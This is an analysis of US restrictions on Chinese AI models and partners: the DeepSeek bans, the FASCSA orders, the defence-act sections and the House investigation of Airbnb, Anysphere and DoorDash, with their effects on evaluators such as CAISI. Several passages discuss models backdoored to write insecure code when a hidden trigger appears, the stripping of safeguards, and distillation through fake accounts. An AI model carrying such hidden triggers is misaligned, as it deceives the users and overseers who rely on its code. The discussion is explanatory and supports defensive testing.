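RPI stresses that the ban depends on the lists and not on a partner's country, but it gets closer to a country-based ban as the lists grow. They already include large universities such as Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. About 40 per cent of US articles in 2022 had a foreign co-author, according to Research & Development World, but that figure covers every field and country, so only a fraction of those papers would involve a listed Chinese institution.

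Much of the public opposition has been to OMB's broader rule. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the rule drew nearly 500,000 public comments, and that *The Washington Post* analysed 50,000 of them and found at least 88 per cent opposed. The rule would also change how the government chooses and ends grants, so these numbers are a poor measure of opinion on Chinese partners. AFT objected that NSF's new guidance would impose OMB's changes before they were final and burden universities.

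That pressure had some effect. After receiving 3,277 public responses, NSF dropped four provisions it had borrowed from OMB, including a ban on using grants to pay publication costs. None of the four concerned listed organisations, and NSF kept the ban involving those organisations on the same timetable as the guidance.

Universities are extending their checks to partners the ban doesn't cover. RPI strongly encourages its researchers to consult its export control team before they start or continue any international collaboration, so researchers may now go through a compliance check even before working on a joint benchmark with a British university.

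## The DeepSeek bans on government systems

NSF and Pentagon funding conditions limit whom researchers may work with. Federal and state governments have also banned DeepSeek's apps and AI models from their own systems. These bans can stop a government evaluator from running a model that anyone else may download, even if no Chinese partner is involved.

DeepSeek's app, website and paid API send every prompt to the company's servers. But its models are open-weight, so an evaluator can run them on a machine with no internet connection, and companies such as Microsoft run them in their own data centres. The first bans mainly covered the app and the website, while the latest appears to cover every way of using DeepSeek on a civilian agency's systems.

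### The first blocks, in early 2025

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Its app became the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The article compares officials' worries about DeepSeek with those behind an earlier federal rule against Huawei equipment.

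Agencies began restricting DeepSeek within days, each at its own discretion, as no law required them to. The Defense Information Systems Agency, part of the Pentagon, began blocking it on 28 January, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Department of Agriculture blocked it the same day with a Microsoft security product that rates sites by risk. The Transportation Department followed on 30 January but at first had trouble blocking every web address that DeepSeek used, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. NASA, the Navy and the House of Representatives also restricted it.

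The blocks probably affected ordinary staff very little. In June 2025, FedScoop could confirm only one attempt to reach DeepSeek from a civilian agency's systems, at the Department of Agriculture, and the block stopped it.

The Commerce Department's ban matters more here because CAISI is part of the department. In March 2025 Commerce emailed its staff telling them not to download, view or access any DeepSeek app or website on government equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*. The email, as reported, did not mention model weights. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, so the ban evidently didn't prevent testing. Commerce may have thought the ban didn't cover weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or may have exempted its testers.

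At about the same time, Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that Tennessee also has restrictions.

### Two sections of the defence act

Congress wrote some of these limits into the annual defence act for fiscal 2026, in late 2025. Section 1532 prohibits the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI systems from DeepSeek and High-Flyer, and also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A Pentagon tester therefore can't avoid the ban by switching from DeepSeek to Alibaba's Qwen or Zhipu AI's GLM.

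The section applies to AI "systems", a broader term than apps. A model running on a Pentagon server from downloaded weights is an AI system in the ordinary sense, so the ban probably covers local use too. But the secretary of defense can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, and for some military work such as counterterrorism. A Pentagon laboratory could therefore test DeepSeek legally under a waiver.

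Section 6604 requires the director of national intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems. According to ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, the ban covers the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service on the agencies' national security systems, including systems that contractors run for them. The word "application" fits the app and the hosted service better than a file of weights. The section allows exceptions for national security and research if the agency takes steps to reduce the risk. It does not cover other Chinese developers.

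Neither section binds CAISI, which is a civilian body. A university or non-profit that does no defence or intelligence work can ignore both.

### How a FASCSA order works

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets the government ban a supplier's technology from federal systems without a new law for each company. It grew out of a 2017 Department of Homeland Security directive that banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's article *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, published on Mondaq.

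The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, starts the process by investigating a supplier. If it considers the risk too high, it recommends that agencies stop buying the supplier's products ("exclusion"), take them off their systems ("removal") or both. It also notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond.

The council can only recommend an order. The secretary of homeland security decides for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for defence systems and the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt, change or reject the recommendation. The government publishes the orders but not the recommendations. A supplier can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of receiving notice.

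For years nobody used this power. The council finished its procedures in 2021, and the rules for contractors followed in October 2023, according to The National Law Review. The first order came in September 2025, when the director of national intelligence banned Acronis, a Swiss backup and security software company, from the intelligence agencies.

An order also affects private organisations through a standard clause in some federal contracts. The clause requires contractors to watch for new orders, check whether they use a banned product in their government work and report what they find.

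### The three DeepSeek orders

All three officials have now issued orders against DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The defence and intelligence orders consist only of spreadsheet entries on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, and give no reasons.

The civilian order is the broadest and the best documented. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, and it took effect that day, but the Federal Register did not publish a notice of it until 20 October. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, unlike the other accounts.)

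The exclusion part bars civilian agencies from buying anything from DeepSeek or its affiliates, and removes those companies' products from approved lists and government shopping sites. The removal part requires agencies to immediately remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The removal requirement does not cover agencies' national security systems or their separate systems for the most sensitive intelligence.

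An evaluator might argue that downloading DeepSeek's weights isn't a purchase because they are free. That argument may work against the order's exclusion requirement, but not against its removal requirement, which concerns what is on an agency's systems, however it got there. DHS also seems unlikely to have meant to leave the weights out, because the order identifies DeepSeek's free open-source models as a source of the threat.

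The phrase about third-party products is harder to interpret. It clearly covers a chatbot that a vendor has built on DeepSeek's weights, and almost certainly covers a model that someone else made by training those weights further. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a Chinese or American model whose developer only borrowed a design from DeepSeek's published papers, or a program that an engineer wrote with DeepSeek's help. The law firm Wiley, in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), paraphrases it as products "created using DeepSeek", which could include the engineer's program.

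| Measure | Whose systems | What it covers | Other Chinese developers? | Room for testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department ban, March 2025 | The department's equipment | DeepSeek apps and websites | No | None reported, but CAISI tested V4 Pro in 2026 |
| State bans, from early 2025 | State government devices | Varies by state | In some states | Varies by state |
| Section 1532 | Defense Department | AI systems, probably including local weights | Yes | Case-by-case waiver for research and evaluation |
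| Section 6604 | Intelligence agencies | The DeepSeek application and its successors | No | Exception for research |
| DHS order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies, and contractors' work for them | DeepSeek products, and others' products built with them | Only if built with DeepSeek | By exception, with a 60-day limit on requests |
| Defence and intelligence orders | Defence and intelligence systems, and contractors' work for them | Products and services of DeepSeek and its affiliates | No | Unclear |

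The last row is marked "unclear" because a waiver under section 1532 lifts that section's ban but may not lift the separate FASCSA order. A Pentagon laboratory would be wise to get permission under both.

DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer that the DHS order names. In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale by training on their answers. The advisory removed nothing from any agency's systems. A civilian agency can therefore still run Zhipu's GLM-5.2 but needs special permission to run DeepSeek's V4 Pro, even though Zhipu is on the Entity List and DeepSeek isn't.

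### CAISI and the exception window

The order binds civilian bodies such as CAISI, and no published account of it mentions a standing exemption for testing. An isolated server that CAISI uses only for tests is still an agency system, so on a plain reading of the order, CAISI had to delete its copies of DeepSeek's models in July.

The agency could have asked for an exception. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), a request must name the order and the product, describe the exception, explain why the agency needs the exception, and set out other steps to reduce the risk. The agency can cite a mission-critical function or the national interest. CISA then approves or refuses the request in writing.

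CAISI would have had a good case on both grounds. Because testing can be done offline, it could also have offered to disconnect the machine from the network, a safeguard most agencies can't offer.

Requests were due within 60 days of the order's issuance, by 22 September, and the notice came out four weeks after that. Agencies had presumably received the order directly, so CAISI may have known in time. But outsiders could not have urged CAISI to apply or offered evidence for its case before the deadline. A request also had to describe the product, so one limited to V4 Pro might not cover its successor.

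CyberScoop instead describes the rule as a requirement to ask 60 days in advance, which would still let CAISI apply if it gave two months' notice before each test. ExecutiveGov's version is more likely to be correct, since TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* and NDTV Profit also describe a 60-day deadline for requests. DHS could presumably still consider a late request.

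It is unclear whether CAISI has tested a DeepSeek model since 24 July or obtained an exception. The accounts by Wiley, ExecutiveGov and CyberScoop don't mention CAISI. CAISI's last known DeepSeek test was in April, three months before the order. The lack of a newer report is weak evidence that it has run no tests since, because CAISI now publishes less of its work. An agency also has no obvious reason to announce an exception.

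Without one, CAISI could run the test on a national security system, which would fall outside the DHS order, but the defence or intelligence order would then probably apply. CAISI could also read what others publish. The British institute, which isn't bound by American rules on federal systems, also tested V4 Pro.

CAISI's private partners are less restricted than CAISI. The FASCSA clause is part of the government's purchasing rules, and Scale AI and OpenMined work with CAISI under research agreements, which are not normally purchase contracts. Scale could probably run a DeepSeek model on its own servers and send CAISI the scores, since a table of scores isn't a DeepSeek product in any ordinary sense. But if CAISI logged in to Scale's system to query the model directly, it would be using DeepSeek, and a lawyer at Commerce would probably object.

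### A non-profit with a federal contract

Suppose a civilian agency has hired a non-profit to measure how well open-weight models find software flaws. The non-profit planned to test DeepSeek's V4 Pro alongside Qwen, GLM and an American model. Its contract includes one of the two versions of the FASCSA clause that Wiley identifies, FAR 52.204-30 and the newer 52.240-91.

The non-profit now has to leave V4 Pro out of its work for the agency. Contractors may not supply DeepSeek products to the government or use them in performing a civilian contract. Running the model to produce results for the agency counts as such use, even though the weights were free and the non-profit owns the server. Only agencies can apply for an exception, so the non-profit would have to persuade the agency to do so.

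The non-profit must also make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it or its subcontractors have already given the government any DeepSeek product or used one under the contract. It has three business days to report anything it finds. If a project manager discovers on Monday 2 November that a subcontractor ran V4 Pro in August, the report is due by Thursday.

Evaluators are more likely than most contractors to find something to report, because they try out many models. Some use one model to grade another's answers, and if DeepSeek was the grader, the contract work used DeepSeek even though nobody was testing it. A small test tool that a colleague wrote with DeepSeek's help might count as "developed using" it. Reporting a doubtful item is safest, since an unnecessary report does far less harm than a missed deadline.

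The clause covers only the government work, so the same non-profit can test V4 Pro with a private donor's money and publish the results. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not ban private use in general, and the contract clause doesn't extend the ban to everything a contractor does. However, the two projects need separate servers and records, and the non-profit should keep the DeepSeek results out of anything it delivers under the contract until a lawyer has agreed.

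Some contractors will find it simpler to delete every copy of DeepSeek they have, which goes further than the clause requires.

### A researcher at a state university

The federal order doesn't bind a state university as an institution, because the university isn't a federal agency. The order would apply to a professor there through a federal contract that contains the FASCSA clause. A research grant wouldn't normally include the clause, because it is not a purchase contract, but the funder may set its own conditions.

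State bans are the more likely obstacle. A professor at a public university is usually a state employee who works on state-owned computers, but each state decides whether its device ban extends to universities. Texas updated its list of prohibited technologies for state employees and devices on 26 January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Texas updated Prohibited Technologies List for state employees and devices* (2026) lists AI development among the affected activities. A professor at a Texas public university should therefore check the state's list for Qwen, GLM and Kimi as well as DeepSeek, and read the university's own computer policy, which may be stricter.

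Texas's TikTok ban shows how such a rule can affect research. It kept staff at public universities from using TikTok on university devices and networks, so academics who study the app challenged it in Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott. A federal judge upheld the ban in December 2023, finding it reasonable partly because the researchers could still use their own devices. A court might treat a DeepSeek ban the same way.

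An AI evaluator can run the small DeepSeek models on a good personal laptop, but the large ones need a server with several expensive chips. The professor could rent one from a commercial provider with private money, but whether the ban allows this depends on its wording. A ban limited to state-issued devices would probably allow it. If the ban also covers state networks, the professor would at least have to work from home. A ban on using DeepSeek for official work would be more restrictive, because research is part of a professor's job.

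The state's ban would allow a colleague at a private university in the same city to run the weights on a university computer, and a student to run them at home.

University network filters don't always match the state's rule. They usually block particular apps and web addresses, so a filter may stop a professor from opening DeepSeek's website but let them download the weights from Hugging Face. The rule may still prohibit a download that the filter allows. Some filters also go further than the rule and block research that the state never meant to ban.

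### The hosted service and the weights

Most of the reasons DHS gave for its order concern DeepSeek's hosted service. The company's servers are in China, where the law gives the state broad powers to obtain company data. Users give DeepSeek personal information when they open an account, and it may track their devices. A federal employee could type something sensitive into a prompt. Mullin wrote that such information could produce "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes.

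This is a good reason to keep the app off an official's phone. It also matters to evaluators, because a private test question stops being private once it is sent to DeepSeek's servers.

None of this applies to weights on an isolated machine. A weights file is essentially a long list of numbers and can't open a connection to China. The software that runs the model can, but the evaluator chooses that software and can disconnect the machine from the network. If the weights run on Microsoft's servers, the prompts go to Microsoft.

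DHS's one argument about the models themselves was that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. In support, it cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. That research is relevant to anyone with the app, but it isn't evidence about the model weights, which are separate files that run on other software.

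A better reason to worry about the weights is that ordinary malware could be hidden in the model files. Some older file formats can run code when a computer loads them, and some models come with extra program files. An evaluator can largely deal with this by using a format that holds only numbers and checking the extra files.

Hidden behaviour in the model is much harder to rule out. A developer can train a model to work normally until a particular phrase or date appears in the prompt, and then to write code with a security hole. Nobody can yet reliably find this behaviour by inspecting the model's weights, and a tester might ask a million questions without hitting the trigger.

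Such behaviour could be in both the hosted service and the downloaded weights, and disconnecting the machine from the network does not remove it. Isolation limits the damage during a test because the model cannot reach outside systems to attack them. The risk returns when someone uses code the model wrote or lets the model operate tools on a connected computer. Cyber tests often give models this kind of access, so they need careful set-up whichever country the model comes from.

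Agencies that suspect DeepSeek of hidden behaviour have reason to keep it out of their daily work, but the suspicion is a poor reason to block sealed tests, since testing is one of the few ways to check it. NIST has tasked CAISI with looking for hidden backdoors in adversaries' models, and the DHS order makes this harder to do for DeepSeek, the only Chinese developer it names.

DHS also warned that DeepSeek's models could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. This can happen whether people run the weights themselves or use DeepSeek's service. In early 2025 the security company AppSOC found that DeepSeek's R1 model readily produced malware and toxic language, and advised businesses not to use it. But every developer's models make mistakes, and measuring poor safeguards is also part of evaluators'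 work.

The case for a broad ban is mainly practical. DHS can't inspect how every agency has set up every copy of a model, and an employee may not know whether the assistant in a vendor's product sends prompts to servers in the US or China. Anyone can follow a rule against using DeepSeek at all. Most agencies lose little under such a ban because they can use American models instead.

Critics have mostly objected to singling out DeepSeek. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said China opposes stretching the idea of national security too far and politicising technology and trade. CyberScoop noted that some of the privacy concerns could apply to other Chinese and American models. That is true of data collection, but American companies aren't subject to Chinese security law, so the government has some basis for treating DeepSeek's hosted service differently.

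Evaluators could more usefully object that the order makes no general allowance for research. Congress made one in both sections of the defence act, which cover more sensitive systems than CAISI's. DHS could do the same by letting civilian agencies test DeepSeek's weights on machines with no outside connection. The secretary must review the order within a year of issuing it, so the first review is due by 24 July 2027.

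## The House Select Committee on China and Chinese AI models

The House Select Committee on China can't ban anyone from using a model, but its investigations can lead organisations to stop doing things that are legal. In 2026 it and another House committee spent seven months asking American companies why they used Chinese open-weight models, and one company replied that it would look into dropping them. The committees also asked for test records and for contacts with Chinese developers, and an American evaluator with a Chinese partner would have many of both. Neither that investigation nor the China committee's earlier report on DeepSeek was about joint evaluation.

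### What the committee can do

The House created the committee in 2023 to investigate competition with China and recommend policy. The committee often begins an inquiry with a public letter asking for documents or a briefing, and the recipient can legally refuse the request. If someone defies a subpoena, which is a legal order to produce records or testify, the House can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. Knowingly giving a committee false answers can be a crime, even if the person answered voluntarily.

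Hearings let the committee choose witnesses and make its case in public. At an April 2026 hearing, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, called for "decisive congressional action" against China's efforts to acquire American AI.

The committee can also ask an agency to use powers the committee lacks. In a letter to the Pentagon, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued for adding WuXi AppTec and other Chinese biotech companies to the list of Chinese military companies, and noted that it had already asked for some of them to be added. Agencies evidently don't have to act on such requests. In April 2026 the committee planned a report urging the Justice Department to consider prosecutions over the copying of American models, and the Commerce Department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the Entity List, according to The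 Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

A letter from the committee burdens its recipient even when it compels nothing. Lawyers have to read it, engineers have to search old records, and journalists link the recipient's name with "Chinese AI". The members who signed it also vote on budgets and laws that affect the recipient. In 2024 the Georgia Institute of Technology said it would end its partnership with Tianjin University after the committee questioned it. The Chinese university had been on the Entity List for more than three years by then, but the listing alone had not required Georgia Tech to leave.

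How much a letter from the committee's chairman matters depends on the evaluator. CAISI relies on Congress for funding and would find such a letter very hard to ignore. A public university also has to consider how state legislators might react. A non-profit with private donors has less to lose, though news coverage could still affect donations.

### The DeepSeek report of April 2025

The committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025, about three months after DeepSeek's app became popular in the United States. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025) summarises its main findings. The committee found that the app sends Americans' chat history, device details and typing patterns to China, and that the chatbot changes or suppresses its answers on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party in 85 per cent of cases. The committee also thought it "highly likely"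 that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of American models.

The committee's report said DeepSeek "appears to be" using Nvidia chips whose export to China the US restricts, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The committee sent Nvidia a letter demanding an explanation, and Nvidia replied that it follows the government's instructions on sales exactly. Claims Journal (2025) also reports an allegation, based on corporate filings, that DeepSeek has significant ties to the Chinese state through hardware distributors and a research institute, Zhejiang Lab.

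The finding about data concerns the app and provides little information about downloaded weights. The censorship figure is more useful to an evaluator because others can test it. However, the hosted chatbot may filter answers that the same model would give on a private machine.

The report also recommended stopping federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. Congress restricted DeepSeek on defence and intelligence systems later that year, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) followed in 2026. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar linked the DHS order to his committee's investigation and to his own bill for a wider ban. The report may well have contributed to these restrictions, but several agencies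 had blocked DeepSeek before it came out.

### The investigation of Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

On 29 April 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They first wrote to Airbnb, the home rental company, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that they asked each company which Chinese systems it used, why it had chosen them, and what communications it had had with the developers.

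The delivery company DoorDash received a letter in late July. It requested seven categories of documents by 14 August but was not a subpoena, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. The first category covered every model from a Chinese developer that DoorDash had "evaluated or used" since the start of 2025, even if only in testing. The chairmen also requested its benchmark results, security tests and risk assessments. They asked staff, including those responsible for model evaluation, to attend a briefing in person a week later, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*.

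A company that briefly tested Qwen and rejected it would therefore still have to include it in its answer. A model-testing organisation would have to list much of its work.

The chairmen published their report on 20 November 2026. It draws on the companies' documents and briefings, classified briefings, and closed meetings with agencies, industry and academic researchers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies told the committees they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Their other disclosures, reported by several outlets, were fairly ordinary.

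| Company | Chinese models | Use | What it told the committees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen, customised | Customer support, on servers in the United States | It had not paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one |
| Anysphere | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | Base for its own coding model, Composer 2 | It plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models |
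| DoorDash | Several model families | Approved and deployed in its operations | It had no payments or agreements either, and treats the models' outputs as untrusted |

The investigation did not establish that any of this led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak.

Anysphere gave "geopolitical risk" as its reason, according to a sentence from the report quoted in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*. No law required the change, so the company was acting out of caution. The committees alone don't explain the decision, though, because Anysphere also had a commercial reason to move away from Kimi. SpaceX bought the company in August and develops its own Grok models with Cursor's help, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* notes. Anysphere also planned only to explore the change,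 which is a fairly weak commitment.

Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that administration officials have discussed requiring companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use, to discourage such use without banning it. If the requirement covered testing as well as products, evaluators would also have to disclose which Chinese models they test, though most already do.

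### Five findings and twelve recommendations

The joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee hosts on its website, makes five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
- They choose these models for their low cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price.
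- Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models, and American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
- China gives its models away as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, and has begun to charge for some uses.
- The risks grow as the models get more capable, and the models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

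Some figures support the first two findings. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of its American token requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process.) Uren adds that this figure excludes companies that run the weights on their own servers. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a paid interface, but the report does not include an estimate of the cost of running a model privately.

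Congress has not enacted the twelve recommendations. The table groups the main ones by subject and gives their likely effect on evaluators.

| Subject | What the chairmen propose | Likely effect on American evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government use | Ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work | Agencies and contractors would need an exception to test them |
| Critical infrastructure | Remove Chinese models from sensitive functions, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them | Little, unless such a grant pays for the testing |
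| American models | Fund an open-weight programme with public computing and shared evaluation infrastructure | More machines and tests, mainly for American developers |
| Model origins | Set a standard for tracing models, and require a list of the AI components in a product | Easier to tell which model is inside a product |
| Security | Test Chinese models systematically, share threat information and create a board to investigate serious AI incidents | More government demand for testing |
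| Copying and training data | Penalise the copying of American models, and examine sales of American training data to Chinese laboratories | More scrutiny of anyone who sends expert-written material to China |
| Allies | Agree common standards with them | Could favour joint tests with allies |

The proposal to test Chinese models systematically, described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), is hard to combine with a flat ban on using those models on government systems. Because of the DHS order against DeepSeek, CAISI already needs special permission to run that company's models, and a ban on all Chinese models would extend the same problem to Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Congress would have to write an exception for testing into any such law, as it did for the Pentagon in 2025.

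### Differences that ordinary tests may miss

The fifth finding can mean two things. The weaker reading is that a company's usual checks miss a lot, which is true. If Airbnb tests only whether Qwen answers guests correctly, quickly and cheaply, it doesn't learn how the model behaves when someone hides a malicious instruction in a guest's message. Better tests can fix much of this. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, and found security and censorship shortcomings, according to NIST.

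The stronger version is about behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden behind a rare trigger. Uren, who writes about cybersecurity, called the report "a bit handwavy" on this point. He pointed out that any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect, so companies should plan for them wherever the model comes from. Chinese security law still gives Americans a particular reason to worry about deliberate tampering, though it isn't evidence that any has happened.

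A Chinese partner could help with the modest version, for example by writing good tests of how a model behaves in Chinese. The stronger version gives Americans a reason to keep some methods to themselves, because an evaluator who tells a state-backed laboratory how she searches for hidden triggers may also be showing it how to hide them better. She could still work with the same laboratory on whether a model's safeguards survive further training, since both sides want to know and neither would reveal much.

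### The visits to Zhipu AI

An annex to the report says people associated with the 1st Bureau of the People's Liberation Army Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu AI's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The report did not say what the visitors discussed.

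In American intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" generally means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't strong enough to support a firmer judgment. If the committees used the phrase in that sense, they think a channel probably exists but accept that they could be wrong. The visitors might have been buying software, asking for help with cyber operations or inspecting the company. The report also has a classified annex, which may contain more detail.

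The committees also collected Chinese military purchasing notices. In one from July, the military sought DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In a notice from October 2024, it sought Zhipu AI's GLM models for a military office network. A May 2026 notice required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to work without internet access. The notices describe what the military wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek.

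These notices are weak evidence against the developers, because the Chinese military can download open weights as easily as Airbnb can. If the committees are right about the visits, those matter more because they involve the company itself.

The allegation does not change the status of the public GLM weights, and Zhipu AI was already on the Entity List. It matters most to someone who wants to help the company directly. Visits from such a unit don't make Zhipu AI a military-intelligence body, so they don't by themselves trigger the export rule on services to such bodies. But since November, an American who offers the company private advice on its cyber safeguards can hardly claim to be unaware that the rule might apply, and would be wise to get a lawyer's written opinion first.

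### Distillation and the September advisory

Distillation means training one AI model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. The committees object to distillation that uses fake accounts, uses proxy networks to make one customer look like many, or breaches the American company's terms, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*.

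The National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of this in their September 2026 advisory. They warned that the practice could affect national security, particularly as AI makes cyber intrusions faster and larger. The House report cites the advisory and says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) notes that the head of the White House science office said in July that Moonshot AI may have run a covert platform for the same purpose.

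The safety argument is that a copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. A lawmaker made this point at a hearing covered in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, warning that the most dangerous knowledge could reach the people most determined to use it. The warning from three agencies is good reason to believe that copying happens on a large scale. It is much harder to say how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from copying, so the report's claim that "much" of the progress comes from it is less certain than the claim that copying took place.

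An AI evaluation can look a little like distillation, since the evaluator also sends a model many prompts and saves the replies. A few hundred questions are far too few to copy a leading model, and testing an open-weight Chinese model takes nothing from an American company. The risk is greater if a joint test compares GLM or Qwen with a closed American model. Full transcripts from that model would be useful training data for a partner such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models. The American side could avoid this problem by sending only the scores.

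The complaint about American training data bears more directly on evaluators' ordinary work. The chairmen want closer scrutiny of American data-labelling companies that sell to Chinese developers. A recipient could also use a private test set with answers written by American experts as training data. The export rules allow most such material to go to an unlisted institute, but a committee that objects to these data sales would probably also object to giving test sets away.

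### The chairmen's case and the replies

The chairmen's best argument is for acting early. In their foreword, they recall that a House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012. Small American phone carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They say AI models will be harder to remove because anyone can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product without naming the original, so by the time a problem is obvious, nobody may know where all the copies are.

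They add that the low prices may not last. Chinese developers are losing a lot of money, with state support, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will, as always, ignore security for a lower upfront cost.

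The foreword also cites dangerous capabilities. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model that five months earlier had been judged too dangerous for general release. The chairmen say anyone can strip the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also mention attackers who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

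These last examples are serious, but they only weakly support the main recommendations. An attacker in Seoul can use DeepSeek whether or not DoorDash does, and a ban on Chinese models in American government offices would not have protected the banks. Testing the models quickly and warning defenders would help more.

Airbnb declined to comment to CNBC and the other companies did not respond, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. DoorDash had told the committees that it verifies model files, accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards. Airbnb said that closed models gave it only "limited flexibility". The chairmen acknowledged in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies may evaluate and deploy Chinese models for their price, performance and customisation.

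Some criticism of Chinese models doesn't apply to how these companies use them. War on the Rocks, for example, warned that users' code and business plans end up in systems that China's security services can access, but Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers.

Defenders of open models object to the thinking behind the restrictions. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that fear of open-source AI is letting China gain ground. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used", though Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Uren agreed with the chairmen that a good American open-weight model is needed, and thought the existing ones from Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab were not as good as the Chinese ones.

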